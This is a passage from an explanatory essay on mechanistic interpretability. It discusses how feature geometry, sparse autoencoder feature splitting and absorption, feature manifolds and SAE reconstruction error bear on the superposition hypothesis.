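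The experiments with linked features do not predict calendar order. These features were active either always together or never together, so nothing in the data could place Monday closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. Producing that order would require features that occur together to different degrees, as words in real text do.

### When interference helps

The later reviewer of Mendel's post had not heard of an improved theory, but two groups proposed one early in 2026. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) kept the toy model's autoencoder and changed the data. Each input marks each of 10,000 common words with a 1 if it appears in a passage of Wikipedia text and a 0 if it does not. The words are the features, so the researchers know every feature, but the words occur together as they do in real writing.

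Their derivation writes out the toy model's readout of feature i before the ReLU, where fᵢ is the feature's value and wᵢ its direction:

‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ

The sum over the other features is the interference, which the 2022 account treats as noise. Suppose now that there is no ReLU, and that the feature values, measured from their averages, vary along no more than m independent directions, where m is the number of dimensions. The best autoencoder then performs PCA and rebuilds the values perfectly. The readout equals fᵢ, so the interference must be

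(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ

Suppose two words always occur together and are stored in one dimension. Each word's direction has a squared length of 0.5, and the overlap between the two directions is also 0.5. When both words are present, each is read as 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the other word contributes a fixed half of the correct answer.

This solution also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths in the example add up to 1, whereas they would add up to 2 if each word were stored separately. In general the total is m, compared with roughly one per feature for the filtering solution. Language models are usually trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours this solution.

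If the two words usually but not always occur together, the ReLU and the bias become useful again. If the squared lengths and the overlap are all 0.75 and the bias is −0.5, the readout for both words is 1 when both are present and 0.25 when only one is. The trained autoencoder treats "Christmas" similarly, returning a value of only about 0.2 when given the word alone. In 81% of the test passages that contain "Christmas", other words, such as "December", bring the readout closer to 1.

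Prieto and colleagues found that months close together in the calendar occur together more often in the text, and that PCA on these data alone gives a circle. The month directions in an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions formed the same circle. A linear readout recovered 98% of the variance of the month features, so the ReLU was hardly needed here. Related words also formed clusters, which were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but came back at 800 when the researchers added weight decay.

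Adding dimensions can remove the pattern entirely. In a smaller experiment with twelve artificial features correlated in a ring, the autoencoder with a ReLU arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. In the Wikipedia data, the months stopped forming a circle at a size where the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer words, still lay in order.

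A latent's position can also be misleading. Even words that the autoencoder reconstructed badly landed in the right clusters, because it placed them along directions they shared with related words. A latent's neighbours may therefore indicate what kind of thing it is about even when the network stores very little about that particular thing.

Prieto and colleagues call the case without filtering "linear superposition", but the name is open to question. Bricken and colleagues defined superposition as representing more *independent* features than there are neurons. If the twelve months vary along only a few independent directions, a few dimensions are enough to represent them without superposition in that sense. Extending the term to cover PCA lets superposition explain the circle, but it makes the hypothesis less specific.

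The account doesn't cover every kind of geometry either. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, using the 1,000 largest cities. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated in the data, but the network still learned a map. A linear readout fitted to some of the cities recovered 98% of the variance in the coordinates of others, and removing the coordinate directions cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 22%. The researchers call such coordinates value-coding features, as opposed to features that only indicate whether something is present.

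They propose telling the two apart by checking whether the geometry matches how often the features occur together. This works for the cities but helps less with weekdays in a language model, which occur together in calendar order and also appear in questions about adding days.

### A circle from a table of counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from word embeddings instead of the toy model. Earlier work had found that a common way of training embeddings amounts to approximating a table of word pairs. The entry for words i and j is

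Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words near each other and Pᵢ is the probability of word i. The entry is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would produce. With enough dimensions, and a simplifying assumption about the table, the overlap between two word vectors equals this entry.

If the entry for two months depends only on the time between them, moving every month forward by one leaves the table unchanged. The overlaps determine the vectors up to rotation, so a single rotation must take January to February, February to March and so on, returning each month to its place after twelve steps. The months therefore lie on a ring, or on a combination of rings in different planes, around which they complete a cycle once a year, twice a year and so on.

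Karkada and colleagues work out the size of each ring. In Wikipedia the entries fall off roughly exponentially with time. For many evenly spaced words, this gives the ring that goes round n times a year a radius proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ measures how slowly the entries fall off. The once-a-year ring is the largest, and can be up to twice the size of the next. A plot of the first two principal components therefore has the months in calendar order on a circle, and the smaller rings appear as ripples in the remaining dimensions.

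The researchers counted word pairs in 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, fitted the curve to those counts, and compared the predicted shape with word embeddings and with the activation vectors of Gemma 2 2B. The shapes agreed closely for the months and for the years from 1700 to 2020, which form an open curve because years don't recur in a cycle. The theory usually got the overall size wrong, which the researchers attribute to the simplifying assumption about the table, but it predicted the relative sizes of the components.

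It also had two consequences that nobody had reported. Plotting any two principal components of the years against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the looping figure traced by a point that oscillates horizontally at one frequency and vertically at another. When a linear readout recovers the year from the first r components, its squared error should fall roughly as 1/r. Karkada and colleagues confirmed both in word embeddings. The curves had kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss the wars that those years are not interchangeable with others.

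In a further experiment, the researchers reset every co-occurrence entry for a pair of months to the value expected by chance. The months still formed a circle in the right order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, because their associations with other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to restore the order. Ten strongly seasonal words sufficed, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not. So a feature's position depends on how it occurs with the whole vocabulary, and the counts for its immediate neighbours are sometimes unnecessary.

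Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain how a language model adapts a word's representation to its context, or the geometry that others have found for hierarchies of categories. By Mendel's test, they have still made real progress on ordered concepts, because the 66 overlaps between pairs of months reduce to one curve that can be estimated from text and explained in a sentence.

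### The four questions for related directions

Nobody had published a prediction that related features would point in unrelated directions, and the toy model implies this only for features that occur independently. The clusters therefore conflicted less with the 2022 paper than with the simplified picture that SAE users had taken from it. Neither the paper nor that picture gave a reason to expect calendar order.

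Prieto and colleagues kept assumption 5 as literally stated, since their autoencoder's loss still depends on the directions only through WᵀW. They dropped two ideas that had accompanied it, that features occur independently and that interference is always harmful. Meaning affects the directions through the text, because words with related meanings occur together. Karkada and colleagues changed more, since in their theory the overlaps reflect how often words occur together even when there are plenty of dimensions.

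The circles and clusters were known before 2026, so they are not new facts by Lakatos's first definition. They do better by Worrall's test, because Karkada and colleagues fitted their curve for the months and years to word counts, without using Gemma 2 2B's geometry. The curve's agreement with Gemma therefore counts in the theory's favour. They did choose two numbers by eye for a similar comparison with a map of US states, but the predicted patterns hardly depended on them. The Lissajous curves and the decoding error were new by Lakatos's first definition too, as was the effect of weight decay on clusters, which Prieto and colleagues derived before they found it.

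Not all the confirmations support superposition, however. Prieto and colleagues' account extends it, but they tested the effect of weight decay on autoencoders that compress lists of words. They also found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer (the type of network behind language models), which they had trained to list the words it had seen so far. It was Karkada and colleagues who matched their theory to a real language model, and their main results assume enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table, so they don't depend on a shortage of space. Their theory doesn't replace superposition, though, since it doesn't explain polysemantic neurons or the success of SAEs.

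The two accounts differ on what happens when a network has more dimensions. In the autoencoders, the directions for the months move towards right angles and the circle disappears, while in the theory of word embeddings the circle remains however many dimensions there are. Comparing language models that vary only in width would be a fair test, though a wider model may also use its extra dimensions to store more features.

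## Feature counts that depend on the size of the dictionary

Before training an SAE, a researcher has to choose how many latents it will have. So far, larger SAEs have kept finding more latents, and many of these replace the latents of smaller SAEs instead of adding to them. This does not fit the assumptions that a network has one definite list of features (assumption 6) and that a good enough SAE recovers it (assumption 7). If both were true, an SAE with too few latents would merge some features and leave others out, but one with enough would find them all, and further latents would have nothing left to represent.

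### One base64 latent becomes three

Bricken and colleagues noticed the effect when they compared SAEs of increasing size trained on the same layer. A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few other characters. A larger one had three, which responded to letters, to digits and to strings that encode ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

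Despite splitting, Bricken and colleagues suggested that a network might have a definite list of "true features", which an SAE with a large enough dictionary could identify. They had chosen a one-layer model partly because it probably has fewer true features, so even a small dictionary might cover them all. If so, a latent in a small SAE blends several true features that lie close together, and a larger dictionary separates them.

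If so, the splitting should eventually stop. Lewis Smith, a Google DeepMind researcher, wrote in 2024 that stronger versions of the hypothesis seem to predict a set of true features on which a wide enough or well-tuned SAE should converge, perhaps with a sudden change in its scores when it does. As far as he knew, nobody had found evidence of this, even in toy models.

Good reconstruction would not be enough to show convergence. Gao and colleagues had pointed out that an SAE could learn one latent for every activation vector in its training data and so reconstruct the data perfectly without finding any features. There has to be a stopping point at a smaller dictionary size, and it has to be identified by a measure other than reconstruction error.

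### Stitching two SAEs together

The most direct test came from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 small, and also used two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B.

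Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs by adding latents from the larger to the smaller and measuring the change in reconstruction error, a method they call SAE stitching. If a latent lowers the error, it is novel, meaning it carries information the smaller SAE was missing. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the stitched SAE now includes it twice. Such a latent, called a reconstruction latent, can replace similar latents in the smaller SAE.

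Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and the closest direction in the smaller SAE. Adding a latent with a similarity below 0.7 in GPT-2, or 0.4 in Gemma, usually lowered the error.

One latent in the 1,536-latent SAE responded to the phrase "make sure". The closest directions in the 768-latent SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. When the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other tokens. The larger SAE's error rose much less, from 2.23 to 2.52. Of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the smaller one, and adding these novel latents cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. Replacing the smaller SAE's other latents with their close matches, the reconstruction latents, then almost always lowered L0. Alternating the two steps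 gave a gradual transition from 768 latents to 12,288.

So small SAEs are incomplete, as Bricken and colleagues would have expected. The latents are not arbitrary, since 94% of them had a close match when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size. But the set of latents changes with the size of the SAE.

The reconstruction latents were harder to reconcile with the idea of a definite list of features. Some of them were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE, as if the larger SAE had combined features instead of separating them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with an example they credit to Smith, in which a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can use one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. An SAE with nine can use one for each combination of colour and shape.

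The sparsity penalty is lower for the nine-latent SAE than for the six-latent one. If the blue and square directions have length 1 and are at right angles, their sum has length √2. The six-latent SAE represents this sum with two latents, each with a value of 1, for a total of 2, while the nine-latent SAE uses one latent with a value of 1.41. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly. With four properties of ten values each, there are 40 features but 10,000 combinations, and an SAE can lower its penalty by learning latents for more of these combinations.

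### Taking Einstein apart

If large SAEs combine features, it should be possible to break their latents down. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of a GPT-2 SAE instead of on activation vectors. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them, on average, to rebuild each of the GPT-2 SAE's 49,152 directions.

Many of the decompositions made sense. For example, the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. To check the decompositions, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary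 SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from an ordinary SAE and retrained its encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse.

Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs of different sizes offer different levels of detail, and that no single size gives a unique, complete and atomic list of features. They recommend choosing the size to suit the task. In their tests, size affected how well a single latent could predict properties such as a review's sentiment, but the effect varied by dataset. They think SAEs may still be useful but are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

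Their evidence that latents are not atomic is weaker than their evidence that small SAEs are incomplete. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and the remaining 45% may include whatever is particular to Einstein. If related features point in related directions, as Prieto and colleagues and Karkada and colleagues argue, a genuine Einstein feature would overlap with the directions for scientists and for Germany because the words occur together. A meta-SAE would then find "scientist" in "Einstein" even if the network had a separate feature for Einstein. The decomposition therefore shows that latents share directions, but not which level of detail the network uses.

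### A "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a fault in SAEs that does not depend on what counts as a feature. They asked whether SAEs have latents for a token's first letter, which is easy to check. One Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead.

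The sparsity penalty can produce this pattern whenever one feature implies another. Chanin and colleagues showed it with four made-up features at right angles in 50 dimensions, one of them active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. Then the researchers let one of the 5% features occur only when the 25% feature did, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". Counting only these two features, the SAE has a choice between two perfect reconstructions:

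| | One latent per feature | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Other words with S (20% of inputs) | S latent at 1 | S latent at 1 |
| "short" (5% of inputs) | S latent at 1 and "short" latent at 1 | Combined latent at 1.41 |
| Average number of active latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average sum of latent values | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The SAE learned to include the S direction in the "short" latent and to keep the S latent off when the word is "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It scores better on both measures.

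They then checked that the real "short" latent carries information about the letter S. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe for S, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. This is about a fifth of the main S latent's similarity. But on the token "short", the "short" latent has about five times the usual value of the S latent, so it contributes about as much of the S direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S over other letters as the first letter of "short". The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the latent before setting it to zero.

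To count such cases, they looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but that all of the SAE's latents for the letter missed. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and its direction was slightly aligned with the probe. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger or sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where several latents together represent the letter. The method also relies on interventions that stop working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token.

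Bricken and colleagues may have seen an early case in 2023. Their latent for Arabic script did not activate on five examples of the prefix "al-", and a different Arabic latent was active on exactly those examples.

Absorption counts against assumption 7. The toy experiment had a definite list of features, each a single direction, all sparse and combined by addition. The SAE had exactly the right number of latents, but it still learned a different set. There was also no superposition, since there were only four features in 50 dimensions, so the fault comes from the sparsity penalty. The SAE did recover the independent features, but this does not settle Smith's question, because it had exactly four latents. The result does not show whether an SAE with forty latents would also find only four features.

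### Nested dictionaries

One response is to accept that features form a hierarchy and build it into the SAE. The best-known design is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025. Its dictionaries are nested like Russian dolls, so the first few latents form a small dictionary, the first several thousand form a larger one, and so on. Training requires each dictionary to reconstruct the activation vector by itself. The smallest has few latents to do this with, which favours general features and leaves specific ones to the larger dictionaries.

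The toy experiment shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the S latent. If this latent stays off for "short", the small dictionary's squared error on that word rises from 1 to 2, which adds 0.05 to its average error over all inputs. Absorption also lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.03 times the penalty's weight, so it reduces the total loss only if that weight is greater than about 1.7, which is almost large enough to turn every latent off.

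The researcher still chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries, so the design doesn't determine how many features there are. It also doesn't resolve the case of the coloured shapes, where neither "blue" nor "square" is more general than the other.

Later designs aim at the same problem. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses Chanin and colleagues' tests for splitting and absorption, and uses the average cosine similarity between each latent and its closest neighbour to measure how much features are combined. It treats a high average as a sign that several latents represent the same information. But if networks represent related features in similar directions, an SAE that recovered them accurately would also have a high average and could get a worse score.

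### The shape each type of SAE presupposes

Splitting and absorption concern SAEs of one type at different settings. Changing the type of SAE also changes which features are found. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that every type has a built-in assumption about the shape of concepts.

In an SAE with a ReLU or a JumpReLU, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. It can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept's activation vectors from all others. No flat boundary can isolate a cluster that other clusters surround. An SAE that keeps the k largest latents is suited to concepts that each occupy their own range of angles. It also gives every input the same number of active latents, although some concepts need one dimension and others need many.

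Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters, where they knew the right answer. SAEs with a ReLU or JumpReLU did badly on clusters that no flat boundary could separate. SAEs that keep the k largest latents had large errors on clusters with more than k dimensions. The researchers then built SpaDE, an SAE in which a latent's value depends on the distance between the activation vector and a learned point, and the number of active latents can vary. It handled both kinds of cluster. They report similar results for a small language model trained on formal languages and for an image model, and they conclude that there may be no single best SAE for all purposes.

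This revision predicts which SAE will fail on which shape, so it is not ad hoc in Lakatos's first sense. In a language model, though, researchers do not know the shapes beforehand. If the only evidence of a concept's shape is that one SAE found the concept and another did not, the assumption about shape can explain any disagreement between SAEs, but only after the fact.

### When a common manifold uses up the latents

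The remaining way to save the hypothesis is to allow features that span several dimensions. If a feature's values fill a curve or a surface, an SAE may use many latents to cover it piece by piece, which researchers call tiling. The number of latents could then keep growing while the number of features stayed the same. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works out when this would happen.

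They treat training as a problem of dividing N latents among the features. If feature i occurs on a share pᵢ of tokens and the SAE gives it nᵢ latents, training makes the total loss

Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

as small as possible, where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on feature i. A feature that is simply present or absent has a loss of 1 without a latent and a small loss with one, and further latents don't help. If all features are like this, the SAE finds them in order of frequency, and N latents find N features.

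Each extra latent that an SAE uses for a manifold may reduce the loss a little more. Suppose that a manifold occurs on 10% of tokens and that n latents leave a loss of 1/n^0.05 on those tokens. One more latent then reduces the average loss by about 0.1 × 0.05/n^1.05. The first latent for a simple feature that occurs on one token in a million reduces it by about 0.000001. Adding a latent to the manifold reduces the loss by more than that until the manifold has about 3,300 latents, so the SAE will use thousands of latents for the manifold before it represents the rare feature.

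For the general case, Michaud and colleagues assume that frequencies fall off as 1/i^(1+α), where i is the feature's rank by frequency, and that every feature's loss falls off as 1/n^β. In the best division, the number of latents per feature is proportional to 1/i^γ, with

γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is greater than α, the loss on each feature levels off fast enough that the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, common features take up a large share of the latents at every dictionary size, and the number found grows only as N^(1/γ). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds five times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was the only manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

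Whether real SAEs are above or below the threshold depends on the shape of the manifolds. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds, an SAE could use dozens of latents on a circle, and at least 10,000 on the surfaces of higher-dimensional spheres, before the loss levelled off. On spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature varied in strength, the loss levelled off at about 2d latents, where d is the number of dimensions. That is enough for one latent in each direction along every axis, the same doubling that produces opposite pairs of dense latents.

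They think this variation in strength is realistic and that the result is probably the strongest argument against the harmful case. The weekday clusters support this view, since their first principal component tracked how strongly the whole group was active.

There is little direct evidence from language models. Michaud and colleagues measured how quickly the frequencies of latents fall off in two Gemma Scope SAEs and found slopes of −0.74 and −0.57. They took these to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but in their formula the slope is −(1 + α), so these slopes would give an α between −0.43 and −0.26. Any positive β is larger than that, which would put the SAEs in the harmless case. Either way, the estimate is weak because tiling and absorption change how often latents are active.

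They also looked for latents pointing in nearly the same direction in Gemma Scope SAEs. Only 10 to 100 latents in some SAEs had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the SAE they examined closely, each of those neighbours had not activated for more than 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not tiling anything. They leave open whether tiling is a problem in practice.

### Manifolds diluted across many latents

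*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines the question in a language model and distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a few latents, about one for each dimension of the manifold's space, are active together and act as coordinates. In shattering, each latent covers its own region and is rarely active with the others. In dilution, which lies between the two, many latents cover overlapping regions, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

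The researchers first built artificial activation vectors from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. An SAE that kept the k largest of its 512 latents captured the manifolds best at around k = 4. It shattered them at smaller k and diluted them at larger k. The number of latents per manifold thus depended on k, which the researchers had chosen.

Then they trained five types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each manifold they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained most of what was left. The reconstruction kept improving even when there were many more latents than dimensions the manifold occupies. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where many of these researchers work, gives the example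 of temperature, where one latent represents cold weather at one end of the curve and another represents extreme heat at the other.

SAEs that use several latents per manifold are not necessarily wasting them. Bhalla and colleagues report that most SAEs represented years with some latents for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade. These may be pieces of one curved feature, but they may also be separate features that the network uses to represent dates. For weekdays, latents were selective for single days. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the days are seven spokes and the arcs between them have no meaning, one latent per day is correct.

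Bhalla and colleagues also tested two ways of grouping related latents. Grouping them by which ones were active together gave the correct groups, but grouping them by the similarity of their directions did not. The comparison covered only three latents for each of three manifolds. Still, it suggests that the crowding test used by Michaud and colleagues could detect thousands of latents packed onto one circle but might miss dilution. It may also help explain why Engels and colleagues, who grouped latents by direction, found so few interesting clusters.

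Bhalla and colleagues suggest that two training runs can give different latents because there are many ways to tile the same curve. This preserves assumption 6 by changing what the list contains. There could still be one definite list, but it would be a list of manifolds, and an SAE would show only fragments of them.

### Which account predicts a number

Each rescue explains why the number of latents differs from the number of features. To support the hypothesis, it should also predict a number that could turn out to be wrong.

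The hierarchy gives no total number of features, because a tree can always have another level. But it can be tested, because it implies that if a nested dictionary has found the general features, its first latents should stay the same when a researcher adds larger dictionaries around it. The account based on the shapes of concepts gives a number for each concept, since the count of active latents should match the concept's dimension. SpaDE came close to this match on artificial data, but only for some settings, and the true dimensions of concepts in a language model are unknown.

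The capacity-allocation model comes closest. It predicts how the number of features found should grow with N, and its experiments imply that a feature that spans d dimensions and varies in strength should use about 2d latents, however large the SAE. A single weekday feature in a plane would use about four latents, compared with seven if each day were a separate feature. Nobody has yet checked these figures against SAEs of different sizes. Bhalla and colleagues found more latents per manifold than dimensions, which is consistent with 2d, but they averaged over manifolds and SAE types.

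The growth law would need values of α and β measured independently of how many features the SAEs find. If researchers choose the values to fit the observed growth, then by Worrall's test the agreement will not support the law.

### The four questions for feature counts

Bricken and colleagues published their hope of finding true features alongside the feature splitting that cast doubt on it, so the hope was not a prediction made beforehand. They also didn't say at what dictionary size splitting should stop. Without that limit, a defender can always answer that the SAE is still too small, and the layer studied in the paper already had SAEs with 256 times as many latents as neurons.

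Most of the revisions concern assumption 7. Chanin et al. blame the sparsity penalty, and Hindupur et al. blame the encoder. Michaud et al. and Bhalla et al. also drop the idea that a feature has only one direction. Leask et al. say they don't know whether assumption 6 is true. No experiment has yet distinguished a network with no definite list of features from one whose list SAEs cannot find.

The revisions have led to new predictions, some of which researchers have confirmed. Absorption implied that the "short" latent should carry the letter S, and that removing that direction should remove the effect. The account of SAE types correctly predicted which SAE would fail on which artificial cluster. These successes support the theory of SAEs, but neither depends on features outnumbering dimensions, and absorption appears even without superposition.

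The same problem affects assumption 2, which is part of even the narrow core. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions. The researchers chose that number of latents, which is 128 times the number of dimensions. An SAE can use extra latents for combinations of features, specific cases of general features or pieces of a manifold, so the usefulness of the latents does not show that the network has that many features. Evidence that a language model stores more features than it has dimensions has to come from something other than the size of a dictionary.

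## The part of the activation that sparse autoencoders miss

An SAE leaves a reconstruction error however many latents it has, and this error makes the language model's predictions worse. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, an OpenAI model. When they replaced GPT-4's activation vectors with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. A common score for SAEs hides this loss because it compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the whole activation vector to zero. Zeroing the vector ruins the predictions, so nearly any reconstruction scores well, and this SAE scored 98.2%.

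In the summer of 2024, Chris Olah proposed that the missing part consists of features too rare for an SAE to learn. If so, it is consistent with assumption 3, and the SAEs are too small. Gao and colleagues suspected that activation vectors also contain something with less structure than rare features. That would contradict assumptions 1 and 3, which together imply that the vectors are only sums of rare features, and larger SAEs would still miss part of the activation.

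### Coffee shops in San Francisco

Olah made his proposal in the same issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* in which he redefined "linear". His team had trained an SAE that found 13 million features in a Claude model, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and about which streets cross. Olah reckoned that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks. That suggests at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found, or 1.3 billion, each correspondingly rarer. Claude can also identify Olah, but the SAE was a long way from finding a "Chris Olah" feature.

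He called such features a kind of dark matter, after the matter that astronomers infer only from its gravitational effects. He thought they might be the vast majority of a network's features, and that without a breakthrough, features rarer than some threshold might be impossible to find. He left open whether a far more efficient form of dictionary learning could find them.

The estimate assumes that everything Claude knows about has its own feature. A network could instead represent a coffee shop as a combination of more general features, such as the kind of business, the neighbourhood and the words in its name. As with the coloured shapes in the previous section, it could then represent a hundred combinations with fewer than a hundred features.

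Even if these rare features exist, they may not explain much of the error. If there are 1.3 billion of them and each is active on one token in 100 million, an average token has 13, and an SAE that misses them all could leave a sizeable error. But if each is active on one token in 10 billion, only about one token in eight has any. Olah thought rare features were less important than common ones, and he did not claim that they account for the reconstruction error.

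### An error that levels off

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes and looked for a formula relating the error to the number of latents N. A power law, in which each doubling of N reduces the error by the same percentage, fitted much better when they added a constant:

error = αNᵝ + e

Here β is negative, so the first term shrinks as N grows, and e is the error that remains however large N gets. For GPT-4 SAEs that keep only the k largest latents on each token, they published a version of the formula that covers both N and k. The table gives its values for k = 32. An error of 1 is what always guessing the average activation vector would give.

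| Latents | Part that shrinks | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 13 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

By this formula, Olah's hundredfold increase would halve the part that shrinks and leave a quarter of the variance unexplained. The last row is a long extrapolation. Gao and colleagues lacked the computing power to train even their 16-million-latent SAE until its error stopped falling, so they could not include it in the series of fully trained SAEs.

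The researchers had not expected the error to have a floor, because an arbitrarily large SAE can memorise every activation vector. Their tentative explanation was that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, ranging down to pure noise. To see how well SAEs reconstruct noise, they trained some on random vectors with 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small. The error fell as N^−0.04, where N is the number of latents, compared with about N^−0.26 for GPT-2 activations. Halving the error therefore takes about 14 times as many latents on GPT-2 activations but over 30 million times as many on noise, so the error on noise looks constant over any range of sizes that researchers can train.

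### What larger SAEs should show

Suppose that only rare features are missing, that they all have the same strength and that feature i is active on a share of tokens proportional to 1/i^(1+α). An SAE that has found the N most common features still misses the rest, and their frequencies add up to roughly

Σ 1/i^(1+α) ≈ 1/(αN^α), summed over i > N

The error from features the SAE has not learned falls towards zero as the SAE grows. On a graph with logarithmic axes, it is a straight line. If the number of features is finite, the line bends downwards as the SAE comes close to learning them all. If there is also noise or some other dense component, the line flattens out.

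Gao and colleagues' curves flatten, which favours a dense component over rare features alone, but a feature manifold could also flatten them. In the capacity-allocation model from the previous section, the loss on some manifolds falls only as 1/n^0.05, close to the slope that Gao and colleagues measured for noise. Researchers had to examine the error itself to find out what the floor consists of.

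### Predicting the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for 329 SAEs from two public collections, trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Joshua Engels had also led the study of the weekday circle. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activation vectors. They fitted linear probes to 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

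One probe, given the activation vector, explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the autoencoder's error, and did worst in the first and last few layers. The token alone was a better predictor in the first few layers. In later layers, the token, the number of active latents and the length of the activation vector all did much worse than the probe.

Another probe predicted the whole error vector, using a matrix B:

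x − SAE(x) ≈ Bx

The probe explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and less for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activation vectors, so the probe could have explained part of the variance just by predicting that shortfall. But then its prediction would have pointed in almost the same direction as the activation vector, and the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

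A missing feature can make the SAE's error linearly predictable from the activation. If the feature's direction is at right angles to everything the SAE has learned, projecting the activation onto that direction recovers the missing part exactly. Mistakes the SAE makes in setting its latents are harder to predict linearly, because the encoder is nonlinear.

Engels and colleagues use "nonlinear error" for the part of an SAE's error that the matrix cannot predict, and measure it as a share of the variance of the activation vectors. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, this share hardly changed with dictionary size when L0 was held fixed. Larger SAEs had smaller errors, but the matrix could predict a smaller share of them, and the two effects cancelled. For example, if the error falls from 30% to 20% of the variance while its predictable share falls from a half to a quarter,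 the nonlinear error is 15% both times. Raising L0 did reduce the nonlinear error.

The same pattern appeared on individual tokens. A small SAE and a large SAE mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly. In a sample of 100 tokens, the predictable error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same on each token. The nonlinear share did fall somewhat with dictionary size in the four other layers reported, but the public collection has too few SAEs for those layers to confirm the trend.

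### Three parts, two of them extrapolated

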